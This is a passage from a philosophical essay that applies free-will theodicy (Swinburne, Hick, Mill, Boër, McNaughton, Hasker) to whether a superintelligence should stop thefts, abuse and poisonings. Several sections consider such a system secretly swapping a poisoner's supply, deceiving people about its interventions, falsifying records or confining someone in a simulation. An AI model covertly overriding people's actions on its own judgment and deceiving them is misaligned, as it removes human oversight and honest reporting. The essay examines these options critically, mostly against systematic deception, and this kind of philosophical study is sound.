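Rooney replies by distinguishing free will, which anything with an intellect and a will has, from the circumstances in which someone might sin. Union with God requires an intellect and a will, and therefore free will, but not sin. He accepts that Mary reached it while grace kept her from sin, and that God could have brought everybody there the same way. Doing so would have been generous, he says, but justice did not demand it. He also denies that there is a single best world that God had to create, so a world with sin can still be good. This may clear God of injustice, but it gives up the idea that some greater good can't be had without wrongdoing, and a superintelligence would need that idea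 to justify letting a theft happen.

Hick's view of character offers another way to reconcile heaven with the freedom argument. He holds that virtues won through right decisions under temptation are worth more than virtues God might have installed ready-made. The blessed could then have earned their inability to sin, and their present state would be so good partly because they could once have sinned. But many Christians believe that children who die in infancy also go to heaven, without having decided anything. If those children lack nothing, nobody needs a history of resisting temptation. If they lack something, they are permanently worse off for having died young, which few believers would want to say.

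Heaven is an imperfect guide to what a superintelligence should do, because the blessed no longer want anything they shouldn't have, whereas Freya, looking at a frozen account, still wants the money. But the doctrine of heaven bears on whether a complete life requires the power to do wrong, and on the traditional view it doesn't.

### Mill on the uses of choosing

Perhaps choice is valuable for what people get out of choosing. John Stuart Mill gave the classic account in the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that people exercise perception, judgment and even moral preference only when they make a choice, and that those who let the world choose their plan of life need only an ape's talent for imitation. People whose desires are not their own have no more character than a steam engine. Mill also thought that nobody can tell in advance which life will suit whom. A coat fits a man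 only if someone makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and Mill saw no reason to think a life easier to fit. Since people are fallible, he argued, they need "experiments of living", some of which will fail.

None of this requires libertarian free will. Mill says in the first sentence of *On Liberty* that his subject is not the liberty of the will, and elsewhere he argued that human actions have causes like everything else. Dora's case supports his view. Her shame at twenty-six led her through the same thoughts as Freya, in the same order, and made her more careful with other people's trust. Learning from a mistake depends on the mistake affecting later choices, and determinism doesn't prevent that.

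Byerly (2017), in *Free Will Theodicies for Theological Determinists*, shows that much of the religious literature can do without libertarian free will too. Hick holds that people develop courage and perseverance only in a world with real dangers and the possibility of failure. A believer who is a determinist can agree, since facing danger builds courage whether or not earlier causes led the person to face it. The same believer can add that some virtues, such as forgiveness and contrition, can be learned only where someone has done wrong.

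Byerly does the same with Swinburne's argument about knowledge. Someone who chooses between helping and harming has to know what does harm, and the first person to commit murder with cyanide must have learned its effects from accidental deaths. So accidents are necessary for serious choices. Byerly extends this to wrongs: to decide whether to become compassionate or contemptuous, people need to know what compassion and contempt have led others to do, and some of that will have been wicked. The reasoning is the same whether or not the choices are determined.

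Determinists still have to explain why God didn't arrange the causes so that everyone responded well to every hardship. Byerly answers that Hick's account of character was meant to explain only the hardships, not people's failures to respond well to them. He admits that determinists must explain the failures in some other way. One of his suggestions is that human nature makes it impossible for people to build complex societies without wronging one another, and he points out that no known complex society has avoided such wrongs. He thinks a determinist can treat our ability to conceive of one that did as only weak evidence that such a society is possible.

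### What a superintelligence could supply

Knowledge is the easiest of these goods to supply without letting anyone suffer the wrong. By the time a superintelligence exists, history already contains more than enough thefts and poisonings to learn from, and Freya could have learned what stealing does to old women by reading a newspaper. Swinburne's argument is therefore strongest for the first poisoning and weakens with each one after it.

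Contrition and forgiveness don't require the theft to succeed either. Suppose the superintelligence freezes the transfer and the bank telephones the aunt. Freya has still tried to rob someone who trusted her, so she has good reason to be ashamed, and her aunt has something to forgive. Her shame might be weaker than if she had seen her aunt wearing a coat indoors, and she might learn less from it. But in the original story, her aunt has to spend two winters in the cold for Freya to learn more.

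A superintelligence could not give people the good of working out their own lives, because it can't do the working out for them. Mill grants that a man might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way without using his own judgment, but asks what his comparative worth as a human being would then be. This is a strong reason for a superintelligence to let people choose the wrong career or marry the wrong person, and to advise them only if they ask. But Mill didn't extend this reason to injuring others. He wrote that when people are stopped from doing that, the means of development they lose are mostly ones they would have gained at the expense of other people's development.

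The frozen transfer does deprive Freya of the superintelligence's trust and of the chance for her decision to affect what happened to her aunt. These are close to the goods that Byerly thought Ekstrom had overlooked.

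## The elder son left in charge: Swinburne on responsibility and the power to harm

In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne (1998) describes a father who asks his elder son to look after the younger one, but says he will watch every move and step in the moment the elder son does anything wrong. Swinburne thinks the elder son could justly complain. The son would be happy to share his father's work, but he can't really share it unless he makes his own judgments about many of the things his father could decide. Swinburne thinks God is in the father's position. If God stepped in at every wrong choice, he alone would decide what kind of world there is to be, and he would leave people only "the minor choice of filling in the details."

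Freya lost some of this responsibility when the bank froze her transfer. Swinburne thinks this kind of responsibility is among the greatest goods a person can have, and that it can be worth the harm that comes with it.

Suppose a father who works nights leaves sixteen-year-old Tom in charge of his eight-year-old brother, Ben. Tom wants to go to a party. Ben would ring their father if he were left alone, so Tom takes Ben's phone, shuts him in the cellar and goes out for five hours. The light switch is outside the cellar, and Ben is afraid of the dark. A superintelligence knows all this before Tom reaches the end of the street. It could ask the neighbour, who has a key, to go round.

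### What makes free will valuable

Swinburne is a libertarian about free will, and he thinks its value depends on its kind, its degree and its significance.

People have unserious free will when they can choose only between good options, and very unserious free will when those options are equally good, as when Tom decides which of two stories to read to Ben. Free will is serious if one option is bad, and very serious if one option is wrong, meaning there is an obligation not to take it, as in Tom's choice about the cellar. Swinburne puts Cohen's morally innocent choices, such as picking a breakfast cereal, at the bottom of his scale, because people who can choose only among goods have little say in whether things go well or badly.

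The degree is the strength of the temptation. Swinburne thinks that anyone who sees a reason to do something is already inclined to do it. People with no contrary desires would therefore always do what they thought best, and people moved by desire alone would always follow their strongest desire. Apart from ties, a free choice arises only when someone believes one option is better but wants another more, as Tom does when he thinks about the party. So God could not make people free to do wrong without giving them some desire to do it. Swinburne considers these desires bad in themselves and among the bad things that freedom requires.

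The significance of a choice is how much difference it makes to the person who chooses and to others. It depends partly on whether the choice succeeds, since a failed attempt changes little. Swinburne uses "responsibility" to mean the extent to which what happens depends on a person's free choices. On the night of the party, Tom has a lot of responsibility for Ben.

Swinburne says that free choice makes a person an "autonomous mini-creator", one of the ultimate sources of how the world goes, and that this is a great good for the person even if he misuses it. On this view, Tom is better off for being able to shut Ben in the cellar, even while he is doing it. This is the claim in Swinburne's account that most needs support. He points out that a child is pleased when his parents trust him with a hamster, and argues that the child can be right to be pleased only if their trust is good for him.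 But the child is presumably looking forward to feeding the hamster, so his pleasure is poor evidence that the responsibility would still be good for him if he let it starve.

Swinburne admits he has no formula for weighing these things against each other. A good act is better when the temptation against it is stronger, but it is also less likely. He is unsure how much better it is to do good despite temptation than to do it gladly and without a struggle. He also distinguishes whether responsibility is good for the person who has it from whether God should give it. It might be good for Tom to have great power over Ben, but a bad idea on the whole to give it to him, because he would probably abuse it.

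### Responsibility and the power to hurt

Suppose the only choice I have that affects you is whether to give you an unexpected piece of photographic equipment. I can't make you unhappy, stunt your growth or limit your education. Swinburne argues that I then have very little responsibility for you, because other factors settle how your life goes and I can only add a little to it. To have significant responsibility for you, I must be able to hurt and maim you as well as benefit you greatly. The more responsibility people have for one another, the more likely it is that some of them will come to harm, and anything that makes the harm less likely also reduces the responsibility.

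Swinburne does not conclude that people should have unlimited responsibility. He leaves open whether a strong team of social workers should keep an eye on problem families, though he thinks their interference reduces the parents' responsibility.

The example of the photographic equipment shows that responsibility requires high stakes, but the stakes can be high without the power to attack anyone. A stranger on a riverbank who sees a child drowning is responsible for whether the child lives, and would be just as responsible if something prevented him from pushing a child in. Tom can do Ben great good by comforting him and getting him out of the house if there is a fire, and great harm by failing to. If a superintelligence stopped Tom only from locking Ben up, Tom would keep most of his responsibility. Swinburne would point out that if it also made up for everything Tom neglected, little would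 depend on Tom. His argument that people would stop helping if they knew a more powerful helper was always ready depends on this second kind of intervention.

To show how much would be lost in a safer world, Swinburne imagines choosing between our world and one with a tenth of its seriousness. In the second world, pain is a tenth as intense and nobody suffers it for more than eight years. Evil desires are a tenth as frequent and strong. People have a tenth of the choices and can make a tenth of the difference. He calls it "a toy world." Most of the starving there would get food even if nobody helped them. The naked would be about as badly off as someone who has forgotten his coat on a chilly day. A few swings of a truncheon would intimidate the average wrongdoer, and children would like their parents' love but wouldn't much mind going without it.

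This is a good description of something people would miss. But the toy world reduces the good people can do as much as the harm, whereas a superintelligence that prevented assaults would leave people as able as ever to teach, nurse and love one another. Swinburne's conclusion is also modest. He says that the toy world would have obvious advantages, and asks only whether a God who made a more serious world would clearly be less than perfectly good. If his answer is right, God could have made either our world or a safer one without doing wrong.

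People have been making the world more like the toy world for centuries, for example by abolishing slavery and feeding the starving. Swinburne thinks they had a duty to fight slavery, although each success reduced some people's power over others.

### Four conditions for permitting an evil

Swinburne doesn't think the value of responsibility is enough by itself to justify God in permitting a wrong. Swinburne (2004), in *The Existence of God*, says that a perfectly good God may allow an evil for the sake of a good only if four conditions hold:

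1. there is no other logically possible and morally permissible way to bring about the good, except by allowing something equally bad;
2. God does bring about the good;
3. God has the right to let the victim suffer, and so does the victim no wrong;
4. the expected value of allowing the evil is positive, so that the good will probably outweigh it.

The five hours in the cellar easily meet the condition that there be no other way if the good is Tom's having exactly this much power over Ben, since he would have less if the superintelligence always let Ben out. But Swinburne compares what God would lose by preventing any one evil to one grain taken from a heap of sand. It makes a small difference, since somebody loses an opportunity, but the heap is still there. By this comparison, letting Ben out this once would take away very little of the responsibility Tom has over his lifetime, while Ben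 has to bear all of the harm that night.

For the good to come about, Tom must have libertarian free will. God can give it to him, but a superintelligence can only hope that he has it. In the 1998 version of this condition, Swinburne requires God to do everything else he can to bring about the good. He also thinks that people are freer when they clearly understand what they are doing. A superintelligence that wanted Tom to make a free and serious choice would therefore have to do more than stand aside. It might remind him, as he reaches for the bolt, how frightened Ben is of the dark. Such reminders would probably prevent some wrongs without taking any responsibility from anyone.

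The condition about expected value is harder to meet. Swinburne believes that not even God knows for certain what people will freely choose, so God takes a risk when he gives Tom charge of Ben. The good of Tom's having the choice and the chance that he will choose well both count in favour of the risk. By the time the superintelligence considers calling the neighbour, Tom has had his choice and has chosen badly. If it leaves Ben in the cellar, the only further good it can give Tom is that his decision goes on having its effect. That would have to be worth more than nearly five hours of terror for an eight-year-old, which is hard to believe, especially as Tom is at a party and not thinking about Ben.

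Swinburne could reply that this calculation gives the same result for every wrong, so a superintelligence that made it each time would always step in, and Tom would never have had real power over Ben. That is a good reason to judge general policies as well as single cases. In *The Existence of God*, Swinburne says people would lack significant responsibility if God normally stopped their bad choices from having their intended effects. But there are many policies between never stepping in and normally stepping in. If the superintelligence stepped in only when Ben was in serious distress or danger, Tom would still decide what Ben ate, when he went to bed, whether he got help with his homework, and whether to be kind to him or make him miserable.

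The story of the two sons supports a policy like this. The elder son complains about a father who will intervene the first time the son does wrong. Swinburne returns to the story in the later book and says that a good parent who has given an elder son power over a younger one will eventually intervene, for the younger one's sake, if the younger one suffers too much. He uses this to argue that God must set some limit to how much people can suffer. A parent can set the limit much lower, and few parents would think it right to wait until one in the morning.

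### The giver of life

That leaves the right to let Ben suffer. Swinburne uses "right" in a thin sense, in which someone has a right to do something if doing it wrongs nobody. He doesn't think people generally have a right to let a stranger suffer for a third person's good, but he thinks parents have a limited right of this kind over their children. They may send a child to a neighbourhood school where he will be somewhat unhappy, to improve community relations. They have this right because the child owes them so much, including his life, food and education.

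Swinburne argues that God gives people far more than parents do, since he keeps them and their parents in existence from moment to moment. God therefore has greater duties to people than parents have, and greater rights over them. He may let one person suffer for another's good as long as he remains on balance the sufferer's benefactor. If someone's life on earth is bad on the whole, God must make it up to that person after death. Swinburne adds that God must also limit how long and how badly he lets people suffer.

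He applies this account to the worst things people have done. He writes that the murder of the Jews in the Nazi camps resulted from bad choices over many centuries by people who spread rumours, wrote propaganda and kept Jews out of jobs and schools. He says it also made heroic choices possible, as when timid people hid Jews in their homes or a guard refused an order. He adds that he is not saying anyone other than God would have the right to allow such things without intervening. He is more explicit about the slave trade, saying that only God had the right to allow it and that human beings had a duty to fight very hard against it.

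A superintelligence did not create Tom or Ben and does not keep them in existence. On Swinburne's account it is therefore in the same position as humans, and his defence of God gives it no right to leave Ben in the cellar. The only difference is that it could do much more than any human to stop such harm, which hardly weakens its duty to try.

Someone might still claim that right for a superintelligence with an argument from Swinburne's *The Existence of God*. He proposes that a benefactor may take back some of the benefits he gives, or attach bad aspects to them, as long as he remains a benefactor on balance. Swinburne has God in mind, but a superintelligence that cured most diseases and ended hunger would be a greater benefactor to most people than their own parents. If the principle applied to it, it would be entitled to let somebody rob or beat them, as long as its benefits to them still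 outweighed the harm.

Swinburne would resist this. He writes that someone who rescues a child from starvation and gives him a good life doesn't gain a right to abuse him from time to time, because the child has rights of his own that limit what a carer may do. He also says that carers may not leave a dependant worse off than he would otherwise have been in order to help other people, because only the dependant can make that decision. Swinburne exempts God from this rule because, before God creates people, there is no way their lives would otherwise have gone. That reason doesn't apply to the superintelligence, because Ben already exists and his night can be compared with how it would go if the superintelligence called the neighbour.

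The same difference affects consent. Swinburne considers the objection that God is like a doctor who experiments on patients without asking them. He replies that the doctor could have asked, whereas God had to decide what sort of people to make before there was anybody to ask. *Swinburne's response to the problem of evil* (Speaks, 2006), a set of course notes, lists two differences between God and the doctor. God has an authority the doctor lacks, and God could not have asked people which world they would prefer. Neither excuse is available to a superintelligence. It lacks God's authority, and the people it affects already exist, so it could ask them whether they want it to let others harm them.

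Swinburne thinks competent adults have a limited right to refuse the life God gives them. He thinks God respects this right by leaving them able to end their lives, though he also thinks it would be wrong of them to do so. This is a poor substitute for consent, since someone who objects to being robbed usually wants to go on living without being robbed. God might have no other way to let people refuse, but a superintelligence could protect the people who asked for protection.

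### McNaughton's objection: rights that no authority overrides

The philosopher David McNaughton doubts that even God has the right Swinburne gives him. In *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, he agrees with much of Swinburne's ethics, including the view that it can be wrong to do what would produce the most good. This view makes theodicy harder. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, would only have to show that the world is better for the evils in it. McNaughton and Swinburne think one must also show that God was entitled to bring about that result at the victims' expense.

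McNaughton argues that Swinburne's limits on God barely restrict him. God has to remain each person's benefactor on balance, but he can always make up any shortfall after death, so this requirement never prevents him from imposing any particular suffering on earth. For practical purposes, Swinburne's God is free to do whatever produces the most good.

The comparison with parents doesn't support so much freedom. Swinburne first says that carers must do what is in a dependant's best interest, then takes this to mean benefiting the dependant on balance. McNaughton points out that these are different duties. A trustee who ought to do his best with a child's money can't answer a complaint by showing that the child made some profit. He says parents have separate duties to feed their child, keep him warm, educate him, respect his rights and protect him from people who would violate them. A parent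 can't excuse failing in one of these by showing that the child benefited on balance. Most parents have no idea whether they have benefited their children overall, but they know fairly well what they owe them.

He also can't find a reading of Swinburne's principle (that greater duties of care bring greater rights) that gives God the rights the defense needs. If the point is that God can provide more than parents can, rich parents should have more rights over their children than poor ones, and they don't. If the point is that God has more to look after, God is like a state, which may conscript people when the community is under attack. But a state has such powers to protect people's rights, and it may not violate those rights in peacetime to create additional good.

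McNaughton reads Swinburne as holding that harming one person for another's good is wrong only because we lack the authority to do it. If so, a being with unlimited authority could do it freely. McNaughton accepts that God has unlimited authority, but thinks some ways of treating a person are wrong whatever authority one has. He allows that it might be right to torture an innocent person to prevent a nuclear war, but not to make a good situation better. God could have made a good world without terrible evils, so any great goods that depend on those evils only make a good situation better.

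A superintelligence would usually be in a similar position. If it prevented the worst crimes, people would still have families, friends, work and plenty of serious decisions to make, so the extra responsibility of being able to commit those crimes would improve a situation that was already good. McNaughton's harshest criticism is about diseases, which Swinburne's God deliberately puts in the world. McNaughton suggests that God might have a better defence for wrongs that he permits but doesn't intend. A superintelligence only permits what Tom does, so it might use the same defence.

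But McNaughton also says that carers must protect the people in their care from others. He allows that a parent may give an older child responsibility for a younger one without constantly checking up on him, but writes that a parent who knew the older child was seriously abusing the younger and did nothing would be a very bad parent. This makes it difficult to apply Swinburne's argument to a superintelligence. If the superintelligence is not Ben's carer, it has no right to let him suffer for Tom's sake, and if it is, it has a duty to get him out.

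### Whether the victim gains anything

Swinburne also argues that the arrangement is fair to Ben because Ben benefits too. He thinks that being of use to others is a great good, even for people who did not choose it and don't know about it. One of his examples is a conscript who dies defending his country in a just war. Most peoples have thought such a death a great good for the conscript. Another is a passenger who dies in a rail crash that leads to better signals. The passenger's relatives may say that at least he did not die in vain, and they mean that it is better for him that his death was of use. Swinburne holds that it is likewise a blessing for someone if the possibility of his suffering gives others the choice of whether to hurt him.

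Swinburne also asks us to imagine choosing, before birth, between two very short lives. One is a few minutes of intense pleasure, like that of heroin, which affects nobody else. The other is a few minutes of the pain of childbirth, which gives life to someone who would not otherwise have lived. He hopes it is obvious that you should choose the second if you want the better life for yourself.

Many people would agree, and the example does show that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes a life go well. But the mother accepts pain to give someone life, and the soldier and the passenger help save other people's lives. Ben's suffering neither gives nor saves a life. He gives Tom the opportunity to wrong him, and Tom had that opportunity whether or not Ben then spent five hours in the dark. The comfort the passenger's relatives find also depends on nobody having known how to fix the signals.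 If the railway had known about the fault and left it until somebody died, hearing that he had been useful would not console them.

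## The paralysed attacker: leaving the choice free and blocking the harm

Suppose the neighbour had let Ben out after ten minutes while Tom stayed at the party, unaware. Tom's choice to lock up his brother would have been the same. Swinburne considers a world in which God deals with every wrong in roughly this way. People can choose between kind words and insults, but the air carries only the kind words. They can reach out to stroke someone, but their hands are paralysed if they try to strike.

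C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, had imagined something similar in 1940. In his version a wooden beam turns as soft as grass when anyone uses it as a weapon, and the air will not carry lies. Lewis thought freedom of the will would be empty in such a world because wrong actions would be impossible. He also thought that if God applied the principle consistently, evil thoughts would be impossible too, because the brain would stop working whenever somebody tried to think one.

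Neither step is obviously right. The man who swings the beam has already decided to hit his neighbour, and it is hard to see how softening the wood could undo that decision. A God who softens beams also doesn't have to go on to control thoughts, since the beam is what would break the neighbour's skull.

### Boër's argument

Steven Boër built an argument on this gap between deciding and succeeding in a short 1978 paper, *The Irrelevance of the Free Will Defence*. Boër grants that free will may have real value, but he says that only the ability to choose freely matters to the free will defense, and people can have that without being able to bring about what they chose. God could therefore let people choose and try as they like, and use "coincidence miracles" to prevent the intended harm. These are presumably events that would pass for bad luck, such as a gun jamming. Dilley (1982), in *Is the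 Free Will Defence Irrelevant?*, calls this proposal "the Boër reform."

Ekstrom thinks free will isn't worth the harm that comes with it, whereas Boër thinks God could have given people free will without that harm. Plantinga's proof doesn't answer Boër, because God would block the harm without determining anyone's choice. A defender of the free will reply has to rely on freedom of action.

But Boër's conclusion, as Dilley reports it, is too strong. Boër claims that God could have given people free will without its leading to any moral evil. Swinburne counts an unsuccessful attempt to make somebody suffer as a moral evil, along with lies and broken promises that hurt nobody, and most people would agree that attempted murder is wicked. God would still need a reason for letting people make these attempts, and the free will defense offers one. The reform makes the defense irrelevant only to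 the injuries.

Michael Coughlan replied to Boër in 1979 with *Moral Evil Without Consequences?*, and Dilley's article followed in 1982. Coughlan's *In Defence of Free Will Theodicy* (1987) argued that the case for irrelevance faces a dilemma. Boër's argument faces a difficulty about what people know. If they don't know that something is blocking their wrongs, they are deceived about their own lives, and if they do know, it is doubtful whether they can still choose to commit them.

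### One poisoning, with and without blocking

Carl and Anton are brothers who own a farm together, and whoever lives longer will get all of it. Carl wants to sell, but Anton refuses. Carl orders a tin of poison, and one evening he stands over Anton's soup with a spoonful of it. A superintelligence has known about the plan since Carl placed the order.

Suppose the superintelligence does nothing. Carl stirs in the poison and Anton dies two days later. Now suppose it secretly changed the order so that the tin contains a harmless powder. Carl stirs it in, Anton finishes the soup unharmed, and Carl concludes that the poison was stale. Finally, suppose the superintelligence announced long ago that it would stop all poisonings and has done so ever since. Carl knows this when he is deciding whether to poison the soup.

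| | Choice | Knowledge | Responsibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocking | Carl decides whether to kill Anton | Carl knows what the poison will do | Anton's life depends on Carl's decision | Anton dies |
| Secret blocking | Carl makes the same decision for the same reasons | Carl is wrong about the powder, and Anton doesn't know that his brother tried to kill him | Carl is to blame for the attempt, but Anton's life didn't depend on it | Anton is unhurt, but goes on living with a man who wants him dead |
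| Announced blocking | Carl can still want Anton dead, but can hardly set out to poison him | Both brothers know where they stand | Carl can't poison Anton, but still affects his life in many other ways | Anton is safe from poison, though not from Carl's dislike |

Secret blocking protects Carl's choice at the expense of the truth, and announced blocking does the reverse.

### Secret blocking and the Principle of Honesty

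Secret blocking does not affect Carl's deliberation. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) discuss a similar case with the philosopher John Harris. A man decides to stay in a room, not knowing that the door is locked. Harris says that the man is not free to leave, and they agree. But they argue that he still stays freely, because the lock played no part in his decision. If he could have got up and tried the door, but didn't bother because he wanted to stay, it would be odd if a lock he never checked made his staying unfree.

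The same reasoning applies to Carl. If he stirs in the powder, he does so freely and is to blame. If he feels ashamed and pours the soup away, he does that freely too, and deserves credit. He has lost only the power to kill Anton, and he doesn't know it.

Swinburne objects that this arrangement is dishonest. He calls a God who secretly blocked every wrong a great deceiver, and compares him to a father who always gives his elder son the impression that he won't interfere, but always does. Under Swinburne's Principle of Honesty, God must not make a world that systematically deceives people about important matters if they have no way to find out. Descartes also held that it would be wrong for God to deceive us, but Swinburne points out that Descartes did not limit the claim to systematic deception.

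The principle comes from what we expect of human teachers. A teacher may give a student an invalid argument that looks valid, without commenting on it, in the hope that the student will spot the mistake. The teacher may not present a false history of a country so coherent that no student could ever discover the truth. With a class, it is enough if the students could discover the truth by working together. God teaches the whole human race over a long time, so Swinburne allows him to leave people with errors that they can correct by cooperating, most within a few years. The principle is also compatible with one person getting a false idea of how the world works, or lying to another.

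Swinburne's objection applies to a virtual reality that nobody could ever recognise as one. He thinks God would be treating people with contempt if he let them believe their actions caused suffering when they did not, and made sure they could never learn otherwise. A superintelligence might be able to build such a world. Carl could spend the rest of his life on a simulated farm, poisoning a simulated Anton, while the real Anton lived unharmed. Boër's argument by itself gives no reason to object, since Carl would choose as freely as before and nobody would be hurt.

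Most people would object strongly to the simulation, but it would also stop Carl's good actions from reaching anybody, which secret blocking does not. On the simulated farm, he might nurse a sick neighbour through the winter, but the neighbour wouldn't exist. With secret blocking, the neighbour exists and recovers, and only the poisoning fails. So the objection to the simulation doesn't automatically apply to secretly replacing Carl's poison with harmless powder.

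Swinburne derives the Principle of Honesty from the duties of teachers, so although a superintelligence did not make the world, it would be strange to exempt one that shapes what everybody learns from experience. But changing Carl's order does not violate the principle, because Carl gets a false idea about only one tin, and any chemist could correct it by testing what is left. The deception becomes systematic only if the superintelligence does this to every poisoner and every attacker. Hasker (2020), in *James Sterba's New Argument from Evil*, accepts that blocking the effects of a wrong in a way the wrongdoer could not have anticipated might work in a particular case. He says people would surely notice if it happened every time. Doctors would wonder why so many people had swallowed poison and none had died. To keep the secret, the superintelligence would have to falsify tests and records,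 which would violate the Principle of Honesty.

Swinburne is concerned with what God owes to the people whose choices he blocks, but Anton has more to complain about than Carl does. He eats dinner every night with a man who has tried to murder him, and he might want to move out if he knew. The superintelligence could tell Anton and the police the next morning. Carl would then find out why the powder failed, and the deception would have lasted only one night. But he would expect the same thing if he tried again, and so would everyone who read about the case. An honest superintelligence that regularly blocked wrongs would soon reveal its policy, whether or not it meant to.

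### Whether anyone can try what they know will fail

Swinburne writes that we could not choose between kind and insulting words unless we thought our attempts to speak would succeed. Hasker similarly says that once people realise that attempts to seriously injure others always fail, they can no longer freely choose whether to do so. If so, telling people that harmful acts will be blocked destroys the choice that Boër wanted to leave free.

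This is partly right. Carl can wish that Anton would die, and he can stir powder into soup, but if he is certain that the powder will do nothing, he isn't trying to kill anybody. Swinburne's condition is too strong, though. People often try things they expect to fail, such as a shot at goal from the halfway line, and they only need to think that success is possible. So Carl could still try to poison Anton if he suspected that the superintelligence made mistakes or that its announcement was a bluff.

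Elsewhere in the same book, Swinburne writes that when the bad effects of an action are uncertain, the temptation to do it grows and the desire to do right weakens. People also deceive themselves about the odds, like the smoker who decides that nobody really knows whether smoking causes cancer. Swinburne calls a choice made in such doubt serious but blurred, since it gives people less opportunity to deliberately go against the good than a choice whose effects are plain. He connects this with the traditional distinction between mortal and venial sins, in which a mortal sin is a grave wrong that someone has considered and knows to be wrong.

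This suggests that announced blocking has a drawback separate from whether it leaves choice free. If Carl were nearly certain of the protection, he might put the poison in the soup out of spite, telling himself that Anton was in no danger. People who would never otherwise have risked killing anyone might do the same, and if the protection ever broke down, some of their victims would die. A superintelligence could reduce the problem by making sure that every attempt led to an arrest. Carl would then have a good reason not to use the poison, though he might be moved more by fear of prison than by concern for his brother.

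Even if announced blocking makes Carl certain that no poisoning can succeed, he can still decide what to do about his hatred. He can resolve to kill Anton if the superintelligence ever stops protecting him, and keep the tin in the barn for that day. By the standard Augustine applied to the would-be adulterer, that resolve already makes Carl a murderer. He could also give up the plan for good and throw the tin away because he is ashamed of having kept it.

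He can also do wrong in many other ways. He can lie to Anton about the accounts, turn the neighbours against him, or leave him to bring in the harvest alone with a bad back. Hasker's claim is about the choice to do serious harm, and people who lost that choice could still choose lesser wrongs.

People have lost choices of this sort before. In a society where everyone believes that curses can kill, a man can try to murder his brother by cursing him, or he can resist the temptation. When people stop believing in curses, they lose both the temptation and the chance to resist it. It would be strange to think that this makes them less free in any way that matters, or that somebody should have kept the belief alive so they could struggle against the temptation. A defender of the free will reply might say that these people can still choose to kill with knives. That is true, but the objection is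 then about how much power to harm people must have in total, and it gives no reason to leave any particular method working.

### Stable laws and a reason to help

C. S. Lewis had another argument, which doesn't depend on what people can try. Free people who live together need a common world that none of them controls. They can speak to each other, for instance, because they can all make sound waves in the same air. If matter changed to suit one man's wishes, nobody else could act in it. Lewis compares the laws of nature to the rules of chess. A player can let his opponent take back a careless move or start with an extra piece, but if he allowed everything his opponent wanted, there would be no game. On this view, God may perform miracles, but only very rarely.

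Hasker agrees that God has a responsibility to maintain a generally reliable natural order. He quotes Hick's description of a world in which a murderer's knife turns to paper and a falling climber floats to the ground. Such a world might still follow regular patterns, but to learn them, people would need to know which uses of a knife were wrong as well as how sharp it was. Hasker thinks science would be much harder there than in our world. He also wonders whether people would have invented agriculture if hunger had never threatened them.

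These are good reasons against softening beams and making climbers float. They have little force against a superintelligence, which could protect Anton without changing any law of nature, by phoning him, alerting the police or cancelling the order. Carl's poison would still kill rats, and a builder could still rely on his beams. The worry about agriculture concerns hunger and other natural harms, which a policy against poisoners would leave alone. The chess analogy does not clearly support Lewis either, since the rules already forbid a player to leave his own king in check, and players can still lose in plenty of ways.

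Hasker also worries that people would have much less reason to protect one another if they knew that God would always step in. The American philosopher James Sterba, whom Hasker is answering, argues that a good God would prevent the worst effects of wrongdoing. He suggests that God could keep bystanders involved by leaving part of the harm in place when they fail to act. In his example, somebody could easily stop a child's abduction but does nothing. God then arranges for the police to catch the abductors before they injure the child, but the child is still left frightened, perhaps badly.

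Hasker thinks this suggestion fails either way. If the remaining harm is serious, God has violated the child's right to protection, by Sterba's own standard. If it is minor, bystanders have little reason to act. Hasker compares the resulting world to a moral kindergarten, where God lets people quarrel over the toys but steps in before anyone gets hurt. Real kindergartens prepare children for a life without constant supervision, but people in Sterba's world would always be supervised.

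The dilemma is fair, but it assumes that people have reason to care about one another because they need protection from serious harm. Anton needs his neighbours mostly for things unrelated to poison, such as help with the harvest and someone to talk to about Carl. In many towns nobody has attempted a murder for decades, and their residents do not seem less morally mature than people in more dangerous places.

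### What success adds to a choice

If the value of a choice lies in making it, blocking the harm removes none of that value. When Carl tries to poison his brother's soup, he shows the same greed and contempt for his brother's life whether the tin holds poison or harmless powder. If he had poured the soup away, he would have shown the same decency in either case. It is hard to argue that what a supplier put in the tin makes Carl a better or worse man, even though courts usually punish murder more heavily than attempted murder.

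To justify letting the poison work, a defender of the freedom argument must therefore say that success adds value of its own. Swinburne does, arguing that even if God were allowed to deceive us, it would be better for us if our choices really made a difference than if we only thought they did. This is plausible for most of what people do. A woman who spends ten years teaching a deaf child to speak wants the child to speak, and would be appalled to learn that she had only seemed to succeed.

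The teacher's case shows the value of succeeding at something good, though, and blocking only harmful acts would leave all such successes in place. It is much less clear that Carl gains anything of value when Anton dies. He gains a farm, but a defender of the freedom argument can't count the profits of a murder in its favour. Apart from the farm, success leaves Carl with a dead brother and a crime he can never make up for, whereas he could still have apologised if the soup had been harmless.

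Swinburne's best answer is that the power benefits Carl. When Carl can kill Anton and chooses not to, Anton's life is partly Carl's gift to him. If a superintelligence would have saved Anton anyway, Carl has only refrained from attempting murder. This is a real loss for everyone who has been tempted to do something terrible and stopped. But few people consider being able to poison their brother a great privilege, and most would gladly give up the power if everyone else had to give it up too.

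Persson and Savulescu compare these values in a more extreme thought experiment, the God Machine, a computer that monitors everyone's mind. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, rape or torture, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the idea, without their noticing. Persson and Savulescu grant that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it. But they call the possible value of the freedom to commit such acts "vanishingly small" beside the harm to the victims.

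Boër's kind of blocking takes much less from the wrongdoer than the God Machine does. Under the machine, Carl would wash up the soup pan with no idea that he had ever meant to use the poison. If the superintelligence blocks only the effect, he knows what he tried to do to his brother, and can be horrified by it or try to make amends. So one can reject the God Machine because it interferes with people's minds and still think that a superintelligence should replace the poison. Carl would then lose the success of his attempt, which has to be weighed against the two days in hospital and the death that Anton would be spared.

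## A world without murder: how much power to harm freedom needs

A superintelligence that stops only poisoners leaves Carl free to kill Anton with a knife. Suppose it goes further and announces that it will prevent every murder and all torture, and always does so. People can still steal, break promises, neglect their relatives and insult strangers.

Nora lives in a world without murder and looks after her father, who has dementia. She can be patient with him for six years, or she can shout at him, spend his pension on herself and leave him in wet clothes until the evening. She knows that if she tried to smother him, something would stop her. What freedom does she lack?

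### Freedom without the worst acts

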